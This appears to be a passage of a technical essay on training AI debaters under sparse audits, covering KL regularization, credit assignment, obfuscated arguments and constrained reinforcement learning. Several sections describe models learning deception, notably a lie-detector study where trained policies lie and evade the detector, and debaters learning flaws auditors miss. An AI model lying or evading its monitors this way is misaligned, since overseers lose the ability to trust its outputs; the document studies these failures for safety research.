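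KL regularization can also protect an honest model between penalties. In a batch without penalties, a flawed argument appears to be worth +1, and the policy moves toward a shift of +1/β. If the reference model cheats 10% of the time, that shift would raise cheating to 23% at β = 1, but to more than 99.9% at β = 0.1. Strong regularization therefore limits the damage until an audit catches a flawed argument, but it also limits how much the debater can learn from its other rewards.

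These formulas assume that the network can represent the best policy. Dymetman shows what can happen when it cannot, using a small model that writes three symbols and is rewarded if the first and last match. The model chooses the last symbol without access to the first, so it cannot remove the invalid sequences while keeping the valid ones in their original proportions. At β = 0.1 it put 97% of its probability on a single sequence, although nine were valid. A debater under a strong penalty might similarly become honest by repeating one safe kind of argument, which would involve a much larger divergence than −ln(1 − q).

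### An experiment with a lie detector

Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, tested how the detection rate and KL regularization affect lying. They built a dataset of 65,000 prompts, each with one truthful answer and one that contradicted information in the prompt. Their lie detector was a simple classifier that read the internal activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. An undetected lie was worth +2, a truthful answer +1 and a detected lie −1.

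The detector influenced training only indirectly. Simulated labelers chose between the two answers to each prompt, with probabilities based on these rewards. They preferred an undetected lie to the truth about 73% of the time. A reward model learned from their choices and then scored the policy's answers during GRPO training.

If the detector catches a fraction d of lies, a lie earns on average

2(1 − d) − d = 2 − 3d.

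A truthful answer earns 1, so lying should earn less than honesty once the detection rate d exceeds one third. But GRPO produced policies that lied in more than 85% of their answers when the detection rate was below roughly 70% to 75%. In one run with a detection rate of 57%, 93% of answers were lies, although by this formula the expected reward for a lie was only 0.29. In another run with a detection rate of 95%, 8% of answers were lies. The reference model, which Cundy and Gleave had fine-tuned on the preferred answers, did not lie at a substantial rate, so GRPO caused most of the deception.

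Those runs used β = 0.1. Cundy and Gleave also varied β. With a detection rate of about 68%, roughly 90% of answers were undetected lies when β was below 0.05, and deception fell toward zero as β increased. With a detection rate of about 91%, β made much less difference. They suggest that the reward model saw too few undetected lies at this higher rate to learn what distinguished them. Ratio clipping probably had only a small effect on these results, because training took two gradient steps per batch and clipped only the second.

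Other models were trained with DPO (direct preference optimization), which learns from fixed pairs of answers without sampling new ones from the policy. Their deception rate rose gradually as detection became less reliable, but stayed below 25% at realistic detection rates. When about 90% of deception was detected, the rate stayed below 10% for every β tested.

The one-third threshold assumes that every lie has the same chance d of being caught. It fails here because the detector responded to features of the answer, and some lies reliably escaped it. GRPO reinforces whichever sampled answers score best, so it could find those lies, which earned +2 however many other lies the detector caught. The policies evaded the detector used in their own training with very high probability, so the detection rate measured on the original dataset no longer applied to the lies they told.

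The KL formula helps explain why β mattered. A lie that is never detected earns 1 more reward than the truth, which multiplies its odds by e^(1/β). At β = 0.1 that factor is about 22,000, so a kind of lie that the reference model tells once in 22,000 answers could become as common as the truth. At β = 1 the factor is only 2.7. These numbers are rough because the policy learned from the reward model's estimates, not the true rewards. When Cundy and Gleave trained a more accurate reward model on the true reward categories, the policy generally lied more at a given detection rate. Its deception rate rose from about 25% to about 90% as detection fell from 88% to 70%.

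When audits are random, the debater cannot make one less likely by changing what it says. But if auditors overlook certain kinds of flaw, the debater can learn to produce those. A larger penalty would not prevent this, because it lowers the reward only for flaws that the auditors catch.

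## Which step of a long transcript gets the blame?

An audit usually produces one verdict on a whole transcript, but a debater writes the transcript turn by turn. Suppose an argument has 20 turns, only turn 5 is flawed, and an audit after the last turn finds the flaw. The penalty should make turn 5 less likely without affecting the other 19. Dividing a reward or penalty among the actions that led to it is called *credit assignment*.

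GRPO and other methods that score whole rollouts give every token in a transcript the same advantage, so a penalty discourages all the turns of a 20-turn transcript equally. The problem is larger for agents that use tools, because their runs are often longer. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of 69 papers on credit assignment, puts them at 10 to more than 100 turns. If a wrong tool call at turn 3 causes the penalty, dozens of correct actions after it can receive the same penalty.

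### Blame that cancels slowly

On average, blaming the sound turns does no harm. In any situation s, the policy's probabilities add up to 1, so

Σ π(a|s) · ∇θ log π(a|s) = ∇θ Σ π(a|s) = 0,

where the sums run over all possible actions a. If the debater's choice at turn 12 has no effect on the chance of a penalty, the pushes against its various options add up to zero over many transcripts. Only choices that change the chance of a penalty keep a net push.

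Singling out the flawed turn takes many penalties. Suppose a transcript has 20 turns, each with its own parameter. The debater introduces the flaw at turn 5 with probability 10%, and chooses evenly between two phrasings at each of the other turns. One penalty pushes the parameter for turn 5 by 0.9M in the right direction. It also pushes each of the other 19 by 0.5M, in a direction that depends on which phrasing the debater used. After n penalties, the correct push totals 0.9M·n, while the random pushes have a combined length of only about 2.2M·√n. The misplaced push is therefore about 2.4/√n times as long as the correct one. Reducing that ratio to a tenth takes about 590 penalties. In batches of 512, if cheating stayed at 10%, that would take about 57 batches at p = 0.2, 570 at p = 0.02 and 11,000 at p = 0.001.

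A severe penalty also lowers the probability of sound turns more before the cancellation sets in. With M = 2,000, a step size of 1 and no clipping, a single penalty cuts the probability of each sound phrasing in that transcript from 50% to about 12%. With M = 100, the probability falls only to 48%. The drop is harmless if the phrasings are interchangeable. But if one of the turns showed a useful habit, such as checking an edge case, the hot stove effect can make the debater slow to relearn it.

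### What a critic can do

PPO usually divides credit by *generalized advantage estimation*, which relies on the critic's prediction V(s_t) before each turn t. After each turn, the algorithm computes how much better or worse things look than the critic expected:

δ_t = r_t + γ·V(s_(t+1)) − V(s_t),

where r_t is any reward at that turn and γ is the discount factor. The advantage of turn t is then

A_t = δ_t + γλ·δ_(t+1) + (γλ)²·δ_(t+2) + …

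The setting λ, between 0 and 1, controls the weight given to later surprises. With γ = 1 and λ = 0.95, a surprise 15 turns later is multiplied by 0.95¹⁵, or about 0.46.

The blame turn 5 receives depends on whether the critic detects the flaw when it appears. With p = 0.02, M = 100 and 10% cheating, a critic that detects the flaw lowers its prediction at turn 5 from −0.10, the average for all arguments, to −1.02, the average for flawed ones. If the critic doesn't detect it, the prediction stays at −0.10 until the result arrives.

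| λ | Turn 5, flaw caught (critic recognizes it) | Turn 5, flaw escapes (critic recognizes it) | Turn 5 on average (critic misses it) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −99.9 | +1.10 | −0.92 |
| 0.95 | −46.8 | +0.02 | −0.43 |
| 0 | −0.92 | −0.92 | 0 |

If the critic recognizes flaws, the average advantage of turn 5 is −0.92 at every λ. At λ = 0, each flawed argument gets exactly that advantage, audited or not, so the critic has turned a rare, severe penalty into a frequent, mild one. The randomness of the audit then affects the last turn's advantage, where it averages to zero over many transcripts. If the critic misses the flaw, lowering λ only moves blame from the flawed turn toward the end of the transcript.

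Critics that evaluate long mathematical solutions seem to miss most errors. In *SPPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) plotted a critic's predictions during such solutions and found that they distinguished right from wrong solutions only near the end, and did not fall at the intermediate steps of failed ones. With γ = λ = 1, which they describe as the standard setting for these tasks, the advantage of each step is the final reward minus V(s_t).

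Their own method gives every token the same credit, which is the reward minus the model's predicted chance of solving the problem. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 48.1% on five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 47.1% for GRPO, 44.1% for PPO and 45.0% before training. So transcript-level credit can beat a poor critic. But every solution in that experiment earned an informative reward, so misplaced credit could cancel out over many rollouts.

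Unlike λ, discounting changes the reward itself. At γ = 0.95, a penalty 15 turns away counts 46% as much as an immediate one. In the debate, the +1 for an undetected flaw arrives at the same time and shrinks equally, so the sign of the incentive doesn't change. If the gain came immediately and the audit result much later, discounting would weaken only the penalty.

### Estimating what each turn contributed

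RUDDER, a method from 2018, trains a network to predict the final reward from the events so far, then uses the change in that prediction at each step as the step's reward. The total reward stays the same, but more of it arrives when the important action happens. A well-trained network would assign −0.92 to turn 5, much as a good critic would at λ = 0. It would also need many examples of penalties before it could learn how much a flaw lowers the expected reward.

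VinePPO estimates the value of an intermediate point in a language model's solution by having the policy write several continuations from that point and averaging their rewards. Under random audits, this estimate would usually be wrong. If 2% of rollouts were audited, there would be an 83% chance that none of nine continuations from just after the flaw would be audited, and the flawed position would then appear to be worth +1.

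A trainer could instead wait until an audit finds a flawed conclusion, then resample continuations from different turns of that transcript and audit each one. Continuations that start before turn 5 would contain the flaw only 10% of the time, while those that start after it would nearly always contain the flaw unless the debater retracted the claim. A binary search over 20 turns needs at most five starting points, so auditing two continuations from each would add up to ten audits per flawed transcript. That is a lot of expert time if each audit takes several experts a week.

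Zhang's survey proves that a trainer can measure a turn's effect by restoring exactly the same state before the turn and comparing the actual action with an alternative under the same later policy and scoring. The average difference in reward is an unbiased estimate of the effect. In a text debate, restoring the state mostly means reloading the transcript. A tool-using agent may also have changed a database or a website, and a text log may omit details that matter. Zhang gives the example of an agent whose action always matches a hidden coin flip and whose recorded reward is always 1. The log is equally consistent with the action helping and with it doing harm.

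*GiGPO* (group-in-group policy optimization) looks for repeated states instead of creating them. As *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (2025) explains, it collects several attempts at one task, finds states that occur in more than one of them, and compares the actions taken from each. *State2State* (2026) gives the resulting advantage as

A = A_episode + ω · A_step,

where A_episode compares whole attempts, as in GRPO, A_step compares actions from the same state, and ω sets the weight of the second term. In an online shopping task, this let the algorithm rank clicking on two different products and moving to the next page of results.

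Debates offer few such comparisons because the state is the whole text so far, and two debates on the same question rarely share a state after the opening turn. Newer methods rely less on exact repeats. *Learning CLI Agents with Structured Action Credit under Selective Observation* (2026) describes HGPO as grouping states hierarchically, and *TRACE* (2026) gives feedback on individual turns without repeated states, sampled continuations or an additional critic. However, dividing the final reward better does not add the penalties that audits missed.

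### Scoring the steps themselves

A *process reward model* is a network trained to score each step of an argument or solution. It could give the debater feedback on every transcript, including the ones that no auditor opens. The usual method is to add up its scores, which can reward a flawed argument. Suppose each of 19 sound steps scores +0.1 and the flawed one scores −1. The total is +0.9, and the debater can raise it further by adding harmless filler.

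PURE, a method from 2025, lets the worst step set the value. It multiplies each score r_i by the weight

exp(−r_i/T) / Σ_j exp(−r_j/T),

which gives nearly all the weight to the lowest score when the temperature T is small. At T = 0.1, the example's total changes from +0.9 to −1.0, and filler no longer helps. Since a turn's credit includes the weighted scores of the turns that follow it, turns 1 to 5 each receive about −1 and turns 6 to 20 about 0. The sound turns after the flaw therefore escape blame, but the four before it don't.

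Taking the minimum suits a chain of reasoning that a single false step would break. It suits an argument built on many independent pieces of evidence less well, because that argument can survive the loss of one. It is also sensitive to false alarms: if the process reward model wrongly flags 2% of sound turns, a third of all honest 20-turn arguments will contain at least one flagged turn and receive its low score.

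### Can a judge find the decisive step?

Penalizing only the flawed turn, or training a process reward model, requires locating the flaw. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models could do this for failed runs of multi-agent systems. They defined the decisive error as the earliest step that, if corrected, would have made the run succeed. Their benchmark, Who&When, has 184 annotated failures. Three experts spent 84 hours labeling them and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels.

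With the best of three prompting methods, GPT-4o named the agent to blame in 53.5% of cases. The highest accuracy for naming the step to blame was 14.2%. On the shorter logs, when GPT-4o did not have the correct answer to the original task, every method found the step less often than random guessing, which finds it 19% of the time. On logs of 93 to 130 steps, accuracy was close to zero.

Newer models do much better. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports a best step accuracy of 52.4% on short logs (GPT-5.6 Terra) and 39.3% on long ones (Claude Opus 4.8). The long test set was so small that a single log changed the accuracy by 3.6 percentage points. The paper also tests simple linear classifiers trained on the internal activations of smaller models. For a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the classifier found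 47.6% of the decisive steps in short logs, while asking the model directly found at most 14.3%.

Some labels in Who&When may not identify a real mistake. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) found in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* that 45% of the hand-crafted failures in Who&When ended when a content filter crashed the run and the surrounding software produced a final answer that no agent had written.

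Many failures have no decisive step. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, replayed 596 failed customer-service runs and found that only 66 (11%) contained an action that made the goal unreachable. In the others, the agent stopped while it could still have succeeded. Labels for such runs conventionally mark the point where the agent gave up, so a rule that always names the last step can score up to 96% without using the transcript's content.

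One way to get reliable labels is to plant the errors. *ReCast* (2026) describes Who&When Pro as a set of 12,326 failed runs, each made by inserting an error into a successful run and kept only if the run then failed. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) tested judges on 311 of these runs, each 30 steps long, from an agent that plays text games. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and o3 found between 56% and 59% of the planted errors. Small models fine-tuned on the labels found almost all of them.

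The fine-tuned models had learned a shortcut, since the agent's recorded reasoning in these runs stopped at the planted error. When Xu and Gao added plausible reasoning after it, the fine-tuned models lost between 31 and 99 percentage points, while GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5 lost at most 9. Shortcuts like this also cast doubt on high scores elsewhere. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) leaves out Who&When Pro's single-agent runs because attribution on them is "nearly saturated", but Xu and Gao found 95% to 100% of the errors in two of Who&When Pro's systems with a word-based classifier that read one step at a time. A judge trained on debates with planted flaws could learn a similar shortcut.

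The next table applies these accuracies to the 20-turn argument with audits on 2% of rollouts. It assumes that a judge who names the wrong turn picks a sound one at random, and that the +1 for an undetected flaw still goes to every turn. The last column gives the number of penalties needed to reduce the misplaced push to a tenth of the correct one.

| Where the penalty goes | M at which the flawed turn breaks even | Penalties needed |
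|---|---|---|
| Whole transcript | 49 | 590 |
| Named turn, right 14% of the time | 345 | 1,300 |
| Named turn, right 39% of the time | 125 | 120 |
| Named turn, right 52% of the time | 94 | 54 |

By this measure, penalizing the named turn works better than penalizing the whole transcript once the judge is right more than about 20% of the time. GPT-4o fell short of that in 2025, and the best models now exceed it. But the trainer must also raise M to make up for penalties that land on the wrong turn, and a real judge's mistakes are unlikely to be random. If the judge tends to blame turns that sound hesitant, the misplaced penalties don't cancel out, and the debater learns to sound confident.

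### When nobody can find the flaw

In an obfuscated argument, neither debater can locate the flaw, even though both know the conclusion is wrong. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) found this problem in experiments with human debaters.

Barnes and Christiano's simplest illustration uses a large number that is known to be composite but whose factors nobody knows. A dishonest debater claims that it has no prime factor below some value X and none above X. At least one of these claims must be false, but an opponent who could reliably tell which would be able to factor the number. They don't think this example would defeat a debate, because a judge could learn to distrust arguments of that form. But they could construct less conspicuous arguments for all the physics questions they were studying.

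In general, the debater chooses a subclaim that would probably be true if the answer were right and has about a 50% chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The debater asserts the subclaim, argues that it implies the answer, and defends both statements in the same way. In a version using formal logic, two rounds produce four statements, exactly one of which is false, and each is equally likely to be the false one. By adding rounds, the debater can make the chance that any given statement is false as small as they like.

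Barnes and Christiano's debates were recursive. In each round, the debaters made several claims and continued with one of them, and whoever won the final round won the debate. Suppose an argument splits in two for ten rounds, which gives 1,024 endpoints, only one of them false. If nobody knows which one, the debate reaches it once in 1,024 attempts. Obfuscation therefore makes detection rare even if a human judges every debate. The break-even penalty is 1,023, or about 51,000 if humans judge only 2% of debates.

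Suppose an auditor has independent evidence that the conclusion is wrong. A rule that blames the step where the debate ended would penalize a sound step 1,023 times out of 1,024. If the auditor picked a step instead, it would be a guess and no more likely to be right. Penalizing the whole transcript makes full use of what the auditor knows, and it is less unfair here than usual because the debater's fault, building an argument out of claims it couldn't vouch for, involves many turns. Penalizing only the false claim would teach the debater little, since it had no way of knowing which claim was false.

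This rule has two drawbacks. An honest argument can be just as long and just as dependent on every step, so an auditor who is wrong about the conclusion would discourage careful reasoning. The auditor also has to know that the conclusion is wrong without relying on the debate, but debate is meant to answer questions that people can't settle on their own.

### Prover-estimator debate

A different protocol might remove the need to find the flaw. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025), a prover splits its claim into subclaims and an estimator gives each a probability of being true. The prover chooses which subclaim to pursue and says whether the estimator's probability for it is too high, too low or about right. The game is zero-sum, and the prover earns a reward in each round if it correctly predicted how the estimator's earlier probability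 differs from what the new ones imply. In the last round, a human judgment replaces the estimator's probabilities.

If one of the q subclaims is false and neither side knows which, the estimator can give each a 1/q chance of being false. The prover then can't reliably show that any of these probabilities is wrong. This lets the estimator express justified doubt about the whole argument without saying where the flaw is.

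The protocol favors honest provers only if their arguments are *stable*. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε. (The July 2026 revision corrects an error in the main theorem caused by an earlier definition of stability.) In a simple recursive debate, where an opponent picks subclaims at random for d rounds, catching one flaw takes about q^d debates. In prover-estimator debate, a useful training signal appears after about ρ^d debates. With q = 10, ρ = 4 and d = 5, the number of debates falls from 100,000 to about 1,000.

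The gain disappears when a single flaw can break the argument. If the conclusion requires all q subclaims to be true, and each has a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion can fail with probability qε. Then ρ equals q, and the training signal is as rare as before. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could support mathematical subclaims with machine-checked proofs and use the protocol for claims that rest on many uncertain pieces of evidence.

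In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train language models with this protocol. Two copies of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model debated reading-comprehension questions, with larger models as the final judge. Training ran for up to 100 iterations. The estimator learned to match its probabilities to the judge's verdicts in every iteration, and the prover learned by GRPO in every fifth iteration.

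Neither the estimator nor the prover learned much. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and the prover's reward was mostly negative. Runs with 3-billion- and 8-billion-parameter models gave similar results. In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter model, the subclaims had little to do with the original claim, and the estimator gave nearly all of them a probability close to 50%.

Guan and Hou conclude that the failure is structural and not merely a matter of scale, because the incentives in the theory do not produce a signal that gradient-based training can follow. Their experiment is too small to establish this. The prover received at most 20 updates in the main run, and its KL divergence from the starting model stayed almost flat. It had barely changed, so the run cannot show where longer training would lead. The debates were also shallow, and none included a deliberately hidden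 flaw. The study does show that small models may be unable to break a claim into relevant parts, and that a trainer should check this before starting reinforcement learning, as Guan and Hou recommend. They also recommend training the estimator separately until its probabilities are reliable.

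## Does a constraint work better than a fixed penalty?

To set M in advance, a trainer has to know what cheating is worth to the debater and how often audits will catch it. It may be easier to say how much cheating is tolerable. A *constrained Markov decision process* builds such a limit into the problem. It is an ordinary reinforcement learning task with a second signal, a cost, and its solution is the policy π that

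maximizes J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d,

where J_R is the expected reward, J_C the expected cost and d the limit. If a rollout costs 1 when it contains a violation and 0 otherwise, J_C is simply the violation rate.

Most methods turn this into an unconstrained problem with a *Lagrange multiplier* λ, a penalty weight that changes during training:

L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ · (J_C(π) − d).

Training alternates between two updates. The policy takes a step that raises J_R − λ·J_C, and then the multiplier moves by

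λ ← max(0, λ + η · (measured cost − d)),

where η is its learning rate. The penalty grows while violations exceed the limit and shrinks when they fall below it.

Suppose the debater loses its +1 for a caught flaw and incurs a cost of 1, so that λ takes the place of M. With audits on 2% of rollouts and no KL regularization, the rate of cheating holds steady only at λ = 49, the break-even penalty. KL regularization changes the λ required. If the reference model cheats 10% of the time and the limit allows caught flaws in 0.05% of rollouts, which corresponds to 2.5% cheating, then by the log-odds formula λ must reach 56 at β = 0.1 and 122 at β = 1. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) proves that the expected cost of the best KL-regularized policy never rises as λ increases, and interprets the right λ as a shadow price for harm.

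A trainer who fixed M at 56 or 122 from the start would be aiming for the same policy. A constraint has the advantage that training finds the penalty, so this advantage depends on how well training can measure violations.

### What one batch can show

Suppose the debater cheats in 5% of its arguments. If 2% are audited, 0.1% of rollouts contain a caught flaw, which is twice the limit. About 60% of batches of 512 contain no caught flaws, so most updates lower the multiplier even though the debater is breaking the limit. A batch with one caught flaw has a measured rate of 0.195%, nearly four times the limit, so it raises the multiplier about three times as far as a batch with none lowers it.

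On average, then, the multiplier moves in the right direction. But the rate measured in one batch has a standard deviation of 0.14%, nearly three times the 0.05% gap that should move the multiplier. Reducing the standard error to 10% of the true rate takes about 100,000 rollouts, or 195 batches, and the policy changes while they are collected.

The multiplier also has no effect in a batch without penalties, because it has nothing to multiply. A constraint changes the size of the penalty but not its frequency, so the debater still drifts toward cheating between penalties.

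### Lag and oscillation

The multiplier responds late even with perfect measurement. The next table shows the average updates, without sampling noise, for a debater with a single parameter, a step size of 1, no KL regularization, and an η of 1,000.

| Batch | Cheating | Multiplier λ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 0 |
| 29 | 20% | 52 |
| 76 | 2.5% | 105 |
| 260 | 0.6% | 49 |
| 470 | 5% | 4 |

Cheating quadruples before the multiplier reaches 49. The multiplier keeps rising until cheating falls back to the limit. The multiplier is then twice as high as necessary and takes more than 300 batches to fall to zero, after which the cycle repeats. Nothing in this simple case damps the swings, but KL regularization would.

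Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, explain the pattern in terms of control engineering. The standard update adds up past errors, which engineers call integral control, and a badly tuned integral controller typically runs a quarter of a cycle behind what it controls. They added a term proportional to the current error and another that responds to increases in cost:

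λ = max(0, K_P·Δ + K_I·I + K_D·∂).

Here Δ is the measured cost minus the limit, I is the running sum of Δ (never below zero), and ∂ is the rise in cost since the last iteration, or zero if cost fell. Each of the three K's sets the strength of one term.

They tested this with PPO on simulated robots that had to reach goals while avoiding hazards. With the standard multiplier, the cost overshot its limit or oscillated in most of the environments. Adding the proportional term damped the oscillations and gave high reward at relatively low cost, which the standard method did not achieve at any learning rate they tried. Making the standard multiplier update faster also removed the oscillations in cost, but the multiplier itself swung between extremes and the robots earned less reward.

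Those robots could incur costs throughout episodes of 1,000 steps, with limits of 25 to 200 per episode, so each batch gave a usable measurement. The debater's limit allows only one caught flaw in about four batches. To damp the cycle in the table as quickly as possible without overshoot, K_P would have to be about 130,000, and each caught flaw would then add about 250 to the multiplier for that batch. The multiplier would drop in batches with no caught flaws, but this would have no effect because there would be nothing to penalize. The debater would therefore in practice face a fixed penalty of at least 190, and cheating would fall well below the limit. Stooke and colleagues smoothed the proportional and derivative terms to handle noise, but smoothing brings back some of the lag.

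They also divided the objective by 1 + λ so that a large multiplier would not produce huge policy updates. At λ = 49, the ordinary reward then has 2% of the total weight. Under plain gradient descent, the debater would learn everything else 50 times more slowly, although Adam would largely undo a constant rescaling.

### Averaging for longer

A trainer can reduce the noise by averaging the cost over many batches. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), which trains models that take images as well as text, estimates the cost with a moving average and updates the logarithm of the multiplier:

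ln λ ← ln λ + α · λ · J_C,

where α is a learning rate and J_C is the cost in excess of the limit. This keeps λ positive, but a multiplier that has fallen to a tenth of its former value then climbs about 100 times more slowly. That is a drawback if a long run of empty batches has driven it down. A long average also reacts slowly. In the table, cheating went from 5% to 20% in 29 batches, while an average over 195 batches would still consist mostly of older data.

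Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues keep the model frozen, so the right λ doesn't change while they search for it. They sample several responses to each of a small set of prompts, score them for reward and cost, and find λ by binary search, which works because expected cost never increases as λ rises. When the model is in use, a score that weights cost by λ guides the choice among sampled responses. A trainer could likewise calibrate a penalty on a frozen debater before training, so that every audit counts toward the same estimate. But the calibration would become outdated if the debater learned new kinds of flaw.

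### Giving every response a cost

Noise is a much smaller problem if every rollout has an informative cost. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan et al., 2023) trained a *cost model* to predict how harmful a response is. Crowdworkers labeled each response safe or unsafe across 14 categories of harm, and separately chose the more harmful of two responses. The cost model learned from both to give unsafe responses positive scores, safe ones negative scores, and more harmful ones higher scores. A near-violation therefore affects the multiplier even if the batch contains no violations.

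After three rounds of training, the share of harmful responses on the evaluation prompts fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. The later rounds also added new prompts from people trying to provoke harmful answers, so the drop cannot be attributed entirely to the multiplier. A more direct test compared the multiplier with seven fixed penalty weights between 0.01 and 100. Low and high weights sacrificed either helpfulness or harmlessness for the other, and even the moderate weights, 1 and 2, improved both less than the adaptive multiplier did, according to GPT-4's judgments. This is evidence for adjusting the penalty during training, but about half of the initial responses were harmful, so it is weak evidence about rare violations.

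A cost model also introduces errors. Dai and colleagues' three successive cost models classified between 85% and 96% of held-out responses correctly. Suppose a cost model for debates were right 86% of the time on both honest and flawed arguments. If 5% of arguments were flawed, about three-quarters of the arguments it flagged would be honest.

In *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) argue that the comparisons distort the scores. For k responses to a prompt there are k(k − 1)/2 comparisons but only k safety labels, so training the cost model to rank responses can push a safe one into the unsafe range merely because others are safer. They also found that the Safe RLHF cost model reacted to alarming words, and scored one refusal as unsafe because it called social engineering "dangerous and unethical". The cost model rated only 94 of 1,000 responses from the Safe RLHF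 model as safe, although human experts judged at least 714 safe. A multiplier driven by such scores would keep rising after the responses had become safe.

### A fixed penalty that switches off

Pandit and colleagues trained their own cost model on safety labels alone and replaced the multiplier with a fixed weight on a *rectified* penalty:

J_R(π) − λ · max(0, J_C(π) − d).

The penalty applies only above the limit, so there is no multiplier to oscillate. They prove that if λ is at least R_max/ε, where R_max is the largest possible reward in magnitude, the best policy under this objective exceeds the limit by at most ε and earns at least as much reward as the best policy that respects the limit. By this bound, keeping the debater's excess below 0.05% would require a λ of 2,000, but any λ above 49 is enough, because the added penalty for further cheating is then larger than the added reward.

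When violations are rare, however, the switch has no effect if the trainer measures the rate batch by batch. A single caught flaw puts a batch of 512 above the 0.05% limit, and a batch without one has nothing to penalize. The method is therefore equivalent to an ordinary fixed penalty with M = λ, unless the batch size exceeds 2,000.

People compared responses from a model trained with a new cost model and a new penalty against Safe RLHF's responses on 1,172 prompts. They judged the new model's response more harmless 677 times and less harmless 455 times, and more helpful 602 times and less helpful 503 times. Because the cost model and the penalty both changed, the comparison does not show which of them helped.

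### Testing before release

Training may stop anywhere in a cycle, so the trainer needs to check the final policy separately. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025) train against a pessimistic estimate of the cost, the sample mean plus a multiple of the standard deviation. They then test the trained model on prompts held back from training. If an upper confidence bound on the expected cost exceeds the limit, the algorithm returns "No Solution Found" instead of a model.

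Their main version uses Student's t-test, with the bound

mean + t · (standard deviation)/√n,

where n is the number of test samples and t depends on the desired confidence. This assumes that the sample mean is close to normally distributed, which is reasonable for graded costs in a large sample. It fails badly for rare yes-or-no costs. A test set without violations has a mean and a standard deviation of zero, so the bound is also zero and the model passes. With 2,000 test rollouts, a debater at twice the limit would pass in this way about 14% of the time, even if the trainer had asked for 95% confidence.

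They also describe a version based on Hoeffding's inequality, which does not assume normality. Certifying a 0.05% limit at 95% confidence this way would take about six million rollouts without a violation, while an exact binomial calculation needs about 6,000. Auditing 2% of those 6,000 rollouts would mean 120 clean audits, which may be practical once at the end of training.

### Constraints under group normalization

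GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation, which nearly cancels M, can do the same to a multiplier. Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, worked out how. The obvious approach combines reward R and cost C into S = λ_R·R − λ_C·C, where λ_R and λ_C are weights that add up to 1, and then normalizes S. Let Z_R and Z_C be the reward and cost after separate normalization, and σ_R, σ_C and σ_S the standard deviations within the group. Subtracting the mean of S and dividing by σ_S gives

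A = (λ_R·σ_R/σ_S) · Z_R − (λ_C·σ_C/σ_S) · Z_C.

The effective weight on the cost is therefore λ_C·σ_C/σ_S, which depends on how much rewards and costs vary in that group. Changing λ_C also changes σ_S, which changes the effective weights of the reward and any other constraint. When a caught flaw accounts for most of the variation in a group, raising λ_C has almost no effect, so λ_C could keep rising without deterring violations any further.

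Like GDPO, their method, Constrained GRPO, normalizes first and combines afterwards:

A = λ_R·Z_R − λ_C·Z_C.

The weights now keep their intended ratio, and no final division by the batch's standard deviation undoes the weighting. For groups with one flawed argument and audits on 2% of rollouts, the break-even ratio of λ_C to λ_R is again 49. Because the two weights add up to 1, the reward's weight is then only 0.02.

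Girgis and colleagues first tested this on a small grid where an agent had to reach a goal without stepping on lava or letting its battery run low. The limit on each kind of violation was 1%, and each update used only 64 episodes. At a 1% violation rate, about half of the updates would contain no violation of a given kind, so this test comes close to the sparse case. With separate normalization, violation rates rose toward the limit and results varied less between five runs. With combined normalization, both rates fell almost to zero even though the multipliers were small, because combined normalization in effect penalized violations far more than the multipliers specified.

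Normalization could amplify even a small penalty on the grid because every violation was counted. It makes the debater's penalty too weak because most of the debater's flaws go undetected, so the division amplifies the reward those flaws earn instead.

The method also did well on a driving benchmark, where a 3-billion-parameter model planned short trajectories. The targets were 99% compliance with three rules.

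| Method | Stays in drivable area | Overall score, real scenes | Overall score, synthetic scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 78.9% | 0.651 | 0.444 |
| GRPO, best fixed weights tried | 76.5% | 0.623 | 0.385 |
| Constrained, combined normalization | 88.7% | 0.743 | 0.436 |
| Constrained, separate normalization | 92.8% | 0.774 | 0.516 |
| PPO with a multiplier | 89.1% | 0.737 | 0.536 |

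The compliance figures are for real scenes. Constraints clearly beat fixed weights here, although Girgis and colleagues tried only two sets of weights. None of the methods reached 99% compliance with this rule, so stating a limit did not guarantee that it was met.

*SafeDojo* (2026) applies the same separate normalization to a robot arm, with a learned network that predicts the probability of a collision at each step. This method raised the share of tasks completed without a collision by 8.25 percentage points over the best alternative. The network learned from 1,500 simulated trajectories, half of which included collisions, so it had far more examples of failure than rare audits would provide.

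A-GRPO goes further and subtracts an extra penalty from each violating rollout after normalization. In *Ranking-Augmented On-Policy Optimization with Adaptive Advantage-Normalization for Constrained Control*, Rownak, Bhatti and Ahmed (2026) point out that one multiplier on the average violation does not identify which rollouts violated the constraint. They trained a controller for a hybrid vehicle that had to end a 3,605-step trip with its battery near a target charge. A-GRPO sustained 75.4% feasibility on average, compared with 27.4% for PPO with a multiplier. The controller received late feedback, but it received it on every trip and the feedback included how far the charge was from the target, whereas most of the debater's flaws draw no feedback.

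### What a limit on the average allows

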